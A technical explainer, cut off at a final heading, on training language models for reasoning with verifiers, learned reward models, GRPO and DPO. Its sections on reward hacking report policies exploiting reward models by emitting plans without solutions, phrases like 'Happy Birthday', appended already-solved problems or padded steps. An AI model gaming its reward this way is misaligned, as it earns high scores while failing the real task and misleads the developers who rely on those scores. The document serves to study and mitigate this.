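# Training models to reason from their own graded solutions or from a learned reward model: cost, reward hacking and dependence on known answers

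## How a model is trained from scores and comparisons

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network first learns to continue a very large body of written text, and its developers then train it further for particular tasks. For mathematics, programming and other subjects that take several steps of reasoning, much of this later training has the model attempt a question several times. The attempts are scored, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that attempts like the better ones become more probable. The scores can come from comparison with a known answer or from a learned reward model, a second network trained to predict how good a response is.

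### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its own behaviour. The policy is the model being trained. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. Sampling means drawing a response according to these probabilities, so the model can answer the same question correctly on one draw and incorrectly on the next. In reasoning tasks, the response usually contains a chain of thought, the working that the model writes before its final answer.

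The reference answer is the known correct final answer to a training question. A verifier decides whether a response passes, and training tries to increase the reward $r(x,y)$. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the open models of that name, extracted the final number from each response to a grade-school word problem and compared it with the reference answer. A match earned a reward of 10, and anything else earned 0. For programming questions, the verifier typically runs the submitted code against a suite of tests. Both methods give outcome rewards, which score only the end result, whereas a process reward scores each step of the working.

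Maximizing reward and nothing else has a known defect. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observed that it turns the language model into a degenerate distribution, since the objective gives no credit for variety and the policy can put all its probability on whatever scores highest. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ (which has nothing to do with the reference answer). Training then aims at

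$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

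This objective has an exact solution, which Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives in a few lines:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the starting policy with each response reweighted by its reward. Suppose the starting policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta=0.5$, every right response gains a factor of $e^{2}$, about 7.4, over every wrong one, and the share of right answers rises to 65%. With $\beta=0.1$ it passes 99.9%. Right responses keep their proportions to one another throughout, so a solution that reaches the right number by a blunder gains as much as a sound one.

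Practical algorithms only approximate this optimum, and developers disagree about how large a penalty they need. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) but only 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where it also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. A ByteDance team dropped the penalty in *DAPO* (2025), arguing that a model can move far from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of thought and that the restriction is unnecessary. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omit it.

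These choices conflict with Korbak and Perez less than they seem to, because unlimited maximization ends in a degenerate distribution but a training run can stop well before that point. ByteDance's team did see responses quickly become less varied in its first runs, and countered this by loosening the limit on how fast improbable tokens can gain probability. In the Tulu 3 experiments, a weaker penalty let the policy drift further, which typically lowered its average score across all evaluations, including those unrelated to the training questions.

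### Who writes, who marks, and how the marks change the model

A training method of this kind involves three separate choices about where the responses come from, where their grades come from, and what rule turns the grades into changes in the network. *DeepSeekMath* classifies methods by these choices, under the names data source, reward function and algorithm. Other accounts combine these choices. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) says that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of each response gives the reward, removes both the reward model and the contrastive loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on pairs of better and worse responses. But a reward model is a source of grades and the DPO loss is an update rule, so a developer can drop one without dropping the other.

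Early papers combined reward sources and update algorithms in different ways. *Tulu 3*, which introduced the name RLVR, kept the KL-penalized objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model with a verification function. It used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains an additional network, the value model, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the value model and instead compares each response with others to the same question. Many developers now use GRPO for RLVR, but *DeepSeekMath* used it with a learned reward model, which DeepSeek had trained on judgements of whether answers were correct.

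| Recipe | Who writes the responses | Who marks them | How the marks change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model reinforcement learning | The current policy | A learned reward model | PPO or GRPO |
| RLVR | The current policy | A verifier, such as a match with the reference answer or a test suite | PPO or GRPO |
| Preference pairs marked by reference answers | The policy, usually in a batch sampled before training | A match with the reference answer | DPO, sometimes with an added likelihood term |
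| Self-judged training | The policy | The policy itself, by majority vote, confidence or grading | Any of these rules |

In every row, the model in training writes the responses, but it supplies the marks only in self-judged training. "Self-generated" therefore refers only to the responses. The preference in a self-generated pair can be determined entirely by an answer key that people compiled, and a model described as learning from its own solutions may still depend on tens of thousands of such answers.

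Offline training uses a fixed batch of responses sampled from an earlier version of the policy, while online training keeps sampling from the policy as it changes. DeepSeek compared the two on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using a method that trains only on the model's own correct solutions. They performed about equally early in training, but online training did clearly better later, presumably because the starting model's responses resembled the current policy's less and less.

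### A GRPO update on one question

Suppose the policy samples eight solutions to one question and the verifier finds six of them right. The rewards are six ones and two zeros. GRPO gives each response an advantage, its reward measured against the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.$$

The mean is 6/8, or 0.75. The standard deviation for $k$ right answers out of $G$ is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{12}/8\approx 0.433$. Each right solution has an advantage of $(1-0.75)/0.433\approx 0.58$, and each wrong one has $(0-0.75)/0.433\approx -1.73$. The eight advantages sum to zero. Because wrong solutions are rarer than right ones on this question, each wrong solution counts three times as much as each right one.

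The update then raises the probability of every token in the right solutions and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. Because all tokens in a solution share one advantage, the update makes all ten steps of a wrong solution less likely even if nine of them are sound.

Clipping keeps each update small. It compares a token's current probability with its probability under the policy that sampled the group. That policy is a recent copy of the model, which *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) distinguishes from the frozen $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. At the common setting of 0.2, a favoured token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.012 before further increases stop improving the objective.

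Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that, apart from clipping and the KL penalty, the whole update for one question reduces to

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_{+}-\bar s_{-}),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar s_{+}$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the right responses more probable, and $\bar s_{-}$ is the same for the wrong ones. The contrast between right and wrong fixes the direction, and the disagreement within the group scales it.

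| Right out of 8 | Advantage of each right response | Advantage of each wrong response | Scale of the update, $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

When all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Only the KL penalty, if there is one, still affects the update, and it pulls the policy back towards its starting point. The all-wrong case is more serious because the model learns nothing from the correct answer, even though the developer has it. GRPO uses that answer only to grade the responses for comparison with one another, and never shows it to the model.

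Unanimous groups, in which the answers are all correct or all wrong, are common. If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, the chance of a unanimous group of eight is $p^{8}+(1-p)^{8}$. That is under 1% for a question it solves half the time and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick report a rate of 44% across the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math data set. *DAPO* discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This was the last in a series of changes, and it raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain in the series.

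*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many samples it takes, on average, to get at least one success and one failure on a question. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number is $1/(p(1-p))-1$, which is 3 at a success rate of 50%, about 20 at 5%, and 100 at 1%. If the success rate is zero, no amount of sampling helps. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) argues that filtering discards exactly the hard problems from which a model has most to learn, and proposes restarting from a promising point inside a failed solution. Restarting alone raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 percentage points over plain GRPO.

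A learned reward model would seldom leave a group without a training signal, because it gives eight responses eight slightly different scores. The drawback under GRPO is that dividing by the standard deviation stretches differences of a hundredth of a point to the same scale as the difference between right and wrong. In a group of eight correct solutions, the update would therefore favor whichever ones the reward model happened to score slightly higher.

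### Reward hacking

Every reward in these recipes stands in for something else that the developers want, and training can raise the stand-in at the expense of the real aim. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the average reward that a policy earns under the reward used in training, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ its average under the reward that expresses the real aim. The two rewards are hackable if there exist policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

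$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house whose three rooms matter equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though cleaning two rooms is worth more. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it never scores a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one.

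Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply the definition to automatic checks. The proxy is the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and the true reward is the share that are correct. A false positive is a wrong response that passes, and a false negative is a correct one that fails. One false positive is enough to make a verifier hackable. A policy that answers correctly half the time and otherwise gives a response that the verifier rejects scores 50% on both measures. Switching to a policy that always gives the one wrong response that passes raises the proxy to 100% and lowers the true reward to 0%.

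The definition of an unhackable pair of rewards is very demanding. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates that theorem and corrects a companion result, under which less trivial unhackable pairs exist for finite sets of policies that meet a mild geometric condition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive.

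The objection is strong if the definition is meant to separate good rewards from bad ones, because nearly every real verifier and reward model would count as bad. But hackability means only that a harmful path exists. Reward hacking happens when training takes such a path, so that the trained reward rises while performance on the intended task falls or doesn't rise with it. Whether that happens depends on how often the policy encounters the flaw by chance and how long training continues.

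### The claim about known answers

Much of the enthusiasm for RLVR and for answer-marked preference pairs rests partly on the claim that known answers make a learned reward model unnecessary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes a strong version of this claim, stating that with a deterministic verifier there is no reward-model error and the only remaining failure is a response that passes without being correct. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that it used no neural reward model on reasoning tasks because it had found such models susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process.

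The Tulu 3 team, whose paper named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), got better results from the verifier's scores alone than from combining them with a reward model's scores. The team still trained a reward model, because PPO worked best when the value model started as a copy of one.

The need for known answers limits what a model can learn from graded solutions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that verifiable rewards typically need problems with accessible correct answers, while a learned reward model can score a new question that has none. However, half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts in *Tulu 3* had no answer, only a constraint on the response that a short program could check. Even when a reference answer exists, it doesn't help GRPO until the policy produces that answer.

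To make *DeepSeek-R1* useful for general requests as well as for mathematics and code, DeepSeek went back to learned reward models. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs and one for safety on 106,000 labelled prompts. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

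## How reward models are trained, and how training exploits them

A learned reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Its developers replace the last layer, which outputs a probability for every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network so that this number predicts which responses are better. The training examples are either comparisons between two responses or single responses labeled correct or incorrect.

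### From comparisons and labels to a score

In a comparison, a person or another model reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, with the responses in random order. The company kept only pairs whose averaged scores differed by more than one point. It also kept the preferred and rejected responses comparable in length, because a reward model can otherwise score length instead of quality.

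The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, give its standard form. If $\hat r(x,y)$ is the learned score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that $y_w$ wins against $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_w)}}{e^{\hat r(x,y_w)}+e^{\hat r(x,y_l)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l))}}.$$

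Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible, by minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BT}}=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)\big].$$

If two responses score equally, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13, so pairs scored in the wrong order change the network most. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, a score is meaningful only relative to other scores, and adding ten points to every score for a prompt changes nothing.

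Correctness labels give a simpler loss. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes the procedure for mathematics. Developers sample solutions from the policy, compare the final answers with the reference answers, and train the reward model to output the probability $p$ that an answer is correct. The loss is $-\log p$ for a correct solution and $-\log(1-p)$ for an incorrect one. Developers therefore need known answers to train the reward model, but can then apply it to questions without them.

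### Scoring the whole solution or each step

An outcome reward model scores a complete response, while a process reward model scores the latest step, given the question and the solution so far. Training a process reward model requires a label for every step, which a list of final answers doesn't include.

People can write the labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. A language model wrote the solutions with one step per line, and human labellers marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative or neutral (ambiguous). The team tried to avoid solutions with obvious errors, since labels on those were less valuable, and retrained its reward model on the latest labels several times during collection. Testing these choices at scale was too expensive.

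Rollouts are a cheaper source of labels. The policy completes a partial solution several times, and the share of completions that reach the reference answer becomes the label for the partial solution's last step. If six of eight completions succeed after step 3 and none after step 4, the error is probably in step 4. Liu and colleagues describe a method, OmegaPRM, that finds the first error by binary search, so a 16-step solution needs about four rounds of completions instead of 16. But these labels measure the chance of success from a given point, not whether the step is correct, since a capable policy can recover from a wrong step and a weak policy can fail after a correct one. Rollout labeling also still needs the reference answer.

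*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) removed that need by using a stronger model. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A 32-billion-parameter model then checked every solution 16 times without knowing the answer, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. The resulting reward model scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the earliest wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions or recognize that there is none. A reward model trained on single checks scored 63.9, and one trained on labels from a checker that had the reference answer scored 66.4.

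The advantage over the checker that was given the answer is small, but Rahman and colleagues offer a plausible reason for it. That checker tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and to reject sound steps in solutions that didn't. The team also labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the synthetic labels. The majority vote matched the hand labels on 89% of steps, and a single check matched them on 76%.

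### What a reward model adds to an answer check

A reward model can still be useful after training, when nobody knows the answer to the user's question. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stop Summation* with a process reward model they had trained on PRM800K. The model ranked 1,024 solutions by DeepSeek-7B to each question in MATH, a set of competition problems. A single solution was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the top-ranked solution 62.6%.

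How much extra samples help depends on the quality of the judge. *AgentV-RL* (2026) trained judges by reinforcement learning, rewarding each verdict that matched the known one. A trained judge built on Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model, selected correct solutions to 76.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, when it had 64 candidates per problem, and to 79.0% when it had 128. An untrained Qwen3-4B did no better with 128 candidates than with 64, and accuracy with another untrained judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fell from 53.0% with 32 candidates to 51.0% with 128. That drop is only ten problems out of 500, but a decline is possible in principle because each additional wrong solution is another chance for the judge to err.

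Graded scores are also useful during training, because a process reward model can distinguish a solution with one mistake from one that is wrong throughout. Cheng and colleagues found that runs with process rewards matched the MATH-500 accuracy of a run that used only answer checks in about 30% of the training steps.

### Why a higher score can mean a worse response

Every reward model makes mistakes, and optimization favours the responses on which it makes them in the generous direction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest case. Suppose the learned score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. A response with learned score $\hat x$ then has an expected true score of

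$$\mathbb E[X\mid \hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If noise and true quality vary equally, a response with a score of 3 has a true quality of 1.5 on average, and the rest of its score is noise. A response with a score of 4 is still better on average than one with a score of 3, so independent noise of this kind reduces the gains but doesn't reverse them.

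The reversals need another explanation, and the most common one is distribution shift. Developers fit the reward model to responses from an earlier policy, and training then moves the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in that data. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that many reward models become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or even format of the reasoning changes. A single reinforcement learning run can change both difficulty and format.

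Gao and colleagues measured the size of the effect. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used these to train smaller proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

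In every case the gold score rose and then fell. Simple curves fitted the results as functions of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$, the distance from the initial policy, with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model. Setting the curves' derivatives to zero gives the peaks.

| Method of optimization | Gold score at distance $d$ | Distance at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
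|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ sampling | $d(a-b\,d)$ | $a/2b$ | $a^2/4b$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $d(a-b\log d)$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |

For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is exactly $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 6 at $n=1{,}000$ and 10 at $n=60{,}000$. The team chose its curve using data up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it also fit at 60,000. For reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly varied with the size of the reward model, while $b$ changed smoothly with it. Small reductions in $b$ have a large effect. With $a=1$, for example, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79.

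Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. The KL penalty offered little benefit over stopping early, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

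The experiment is now four years old and used general instructions rather than reasoning problems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended it to DPO and related methods, and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits them when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. These methods overoptimize even though they train no separate reward model. The preference data are still an imperfect sample of what people want, and a policy can fit them too closely.

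Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, a relationship that Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, prompts that included code and mathematics, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the proportionality were exact, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take $1{,}000^4$, or a trillion, comparisons.

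For the smallest of the three proxy sizes, the plain logarithm fitted the data about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow rate. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates the ideal KL-penalized policy, but they did not test reinforcement learning itself. Their theory also implies that developers should let the policy's distance from its starting point grow only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

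### What happens on reasoning tasks

Researchers can see the learned reward and accuracy diverge within a single training run on mathematics problems, because the answers are known. Cheng and colleagues used their process reward model to train policies on about 8,000 problems, and recorded whether the final answers were correct but did not use that information in training.

Their first design defined the value of a reasoning step as the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, as is usual in reinforcement learning. It collapsed at training step 25. The reward model gave high scores to reasoning steps that laid out a plan, and lower scores to those that attempted the solution and might contain errors. The policy soon wrote plans without solving anything. By training step 80, its average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%.

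Cheng and colleagues then valued each solution by its worst step. Step scores of 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7 sum to 1.9, but their minimum is −0.5, so the good steps can't compensate for the bad one. This kept training stable for more than 200 training steps. At around training step 270, the learned reward rose while accuracy dropped sharply, and the policy began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The polite phrases contained no mathematical errors, and the reward model scored each step from the preceding text alone, so it could not take into account that no solution would follow.

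The team saw this in every run that relied on the reward model alone and called it inevitable. That is a strong claim to base on experiments with one reward model and three small policies, but the way the best results were selected supports the concern. The average of 49.3% for these runs, against 48.3% with answer checks, comes from the best checkpoint saved during training. Identifying that checkpoint required knowing the right answers, because the learned reward was still rising when accuracy collapsed.

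Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found similar failures with two public process reward models. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME. With Skywork's reward model, which estimates the chance of eventual success, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's, which checks each step for errors, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had converged on a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

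Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork reward model had rewarded by rewording solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy, so they attribute 43% of the gain from training to style. The other 57% remained after the rewording, but so few answers were right that it can't have come from much better reasoning either.

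This policy could solve almost no AIME problems, so checking its answers would also have given it little to learn from. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find these weaknesses quickly, but not that known answers would have produced a capable model.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor predictor of whether a policy will exploit it. Cheng and colleagues' reward model had the best published score on ProcessBench at the time, 57.5, and the policy still exploited it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists as an open problem how to certify that a learned judge stays accurate while a policy is being optimized against it.

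### Why DeepSeek left reward models out of reasoning training

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons against using either outcome or process reward models, which are reward hacking in large-scale training and the resources needed to retrain the reward model. Scale matters because a reward model that works well enough in a short run may be useless in a long one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without first seeing worked solutions, went through 10,400 training steps with 512 responses in each, or about 5.3 million responses. Cheng and colleagues also used 512 responses per step, and their more robust design failed after 270 steps. DeepSeek's run was nearly 40 times as long, though the comparison is loose because the two projects used different models and data.

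A company that uses a reward model for millions of responses has to keep correcting it as the policy changes, which adds the cost of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model alongside the policy. A rule that compares final answers needs no such updates, though it can also make errors.

DeepSeek objected to learned rewards in reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but it did use a learned judge elsewhere. To select solutions for a later round of supervised training, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare some of them with the reference answers. This filtering happened between training stages, so the policy had far less opportunity to adapt to the judge's mistakes.

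### Ensembles, retraining and reward models that reason

One defence is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score, so that a response gains little from an error that only one of them makes. Aouad and colleagues list such ensembles among the methods that can mitigate overoptimization, and a paper they cite reports that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Reward models built from the same base model and data tend to overrate the same responses, and taking the lowest score does not protect against these shared errors. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining reward models with different weaknesses, such as the two they studied, but did not test this.

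Retraining the reward model addresses distribution shift. Developers can collect human judgements on the policy's latest responses, which is effective but expensive. Shi and colleagues automated this for chat models. After each policy update, they trained the reward model to prefer the new policy's responses to the old policy's. After two rounds, the policy won 54.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, which tests general instruction-following with GPT-4 as judge. Three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model achieved 47.2%.

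The method assumes that the newer response is usually the better one. If the policy has already begun to exploit the reward model, retraining on that assumption trains the reward model to score the exploit higher. Shi and colleagues guard against this by discarding pairs in which the old reward model scores the older response clearly higher, but an exploited reward model would score the newer one higher, so this filter would keep the pair. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a long run on reasoning problems.

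Rahman and colleagues used a reward model that writes out its reasoning about each step before giving a verdict. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with it averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 44.1% with a version that judged steps without giving reasons and 43.9% with answer checks. The version that gave reasons had scored slightly lower on ProcessBench, 65.7 against 67.5, which is further evidence that such tests do not predict how a reward model performs in training. The reward model had 14 billion parameters and learned from the labels of a 32-billion-parameter model, so the policy trained with it benefited from two larger models, unlike the one trained with answer checks.

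Written reasoning didn't prevent exploitation. Without strict rules on format, the policy appended an unrelated problem it had already solved, and the reward model scored that one instead. Rewards reached the maximum while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues blocked this by allowing only one answer and no text after it. When they added a bonus for the share of correct steps, the policy split simple operations into many trivial steps. When they instead divided the reward by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into one step. They got their best result across six benchmarks by rewarding only the final verdict.

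A small number of known answers may be the most practical safeguard. Cheng and colleagues supplied answers for a random tenth of their problems, about 800, and used the reward model on all 8,000. Training remained about as stable as with answer checks alone, and the average on five benchmarks rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from one benchmark of 40 questions, so the evidence for higher accuracy is weak. The evidence for stability is better, because every run without answers ended in reward hacking.

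## Turning a model's own right and wrong solutions into preference pairs

A developer with reference answers can sort a model's own solutions into right and wrong ones and train on them without a separate reward model. One option is to discard the wrong solutions and train the model to imitate the right ones. Another is to pair each right solution with a wrong one and train the model to prefer the right one, usually with DPO.

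### Learning from right solutions only

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner, an influential method that trains a model to imitate its own right solutions. They showed GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. They kept the solutions whose answers matched the reference answers and fine-tuned the model on them, adjusting the network to make those texts more probable. The improved model then attempted the questions again to produce the next training set. Each round of training restarted from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

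This loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient of the expected reward weights each solution by its reward. STaR uses these rewards unchanged, so wrong solutions have a weight of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. GRPO first subtracts the group's average reward, which gives wrong solutions a negative advantage.

Progress also stops once the model can't solve any new questions. To restart it, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint and trained the model as if it had found the solution unaided. GPT-J trained this way scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. A fine-tuned model 30 times its size scored 73.0%.

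Training a model to imitate its right solutions can also make its wrong ones more likely. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on its right solutions to grade-school word problems. The probabilities of its wrong solutions rose too, and stayed close to those of the right ones. Both kinds of solution come from the same model and share much of their wording and format, so training that only raises probabilities does little to separate them.

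### From the KL-penalized objective to a loss on pairs

DPO separates them by training on comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* from the KL-penalized objective of ordinary reinforcement learning. Taking logarithms in the formula for that objective's best policy, $\pi^{*}$, and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

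The formula expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it. It is hard to use directly, because the normalizing constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they have the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

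The last step replaces the unknown optimum $\pi^{*}$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and chooses its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If $m$ is the quantity in the large brackets, called the margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big].$$

Computing this loss requires only the probabilities that the policy and its frozen copy assign to two existing texts, so training needs no sampling, value model or separate reward model.

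Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the right solution by 2 nats (units of natural logarithm), making it about 7 times as probable, and lowers that of the wrong solution by 3 nats. The margin is then $0.1\times(2+3)=0.5$, and the loss falls to 0.47.

Now suppose that the log-probability of the right solution falls by 5 nats and that of the wrong one falls by 10. The right solution is then about 150 times less probable than before. The margin is $0.1\times(-5+10)=0.5$, and the DPO loss is again 0.47 because it depends only on the difference between the two changes.

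The size of each update also depends on the margin $m$. DPO weights a pair by $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.12 at a margin of 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The Bradley–Terry model allows the better response to lose some comparisons. If rewards are 1 and 0, it predicts that a right solution wins 73% of the time, and the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective has a margin of 1. But when an answer key marks the pairs, the right solution wins every time, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. How far the policy moves then depends on both $\beta$ and the length of training. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, notes that a variant called IPO uses a squared loss to keep the margin bounded.

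### The reward model that remains

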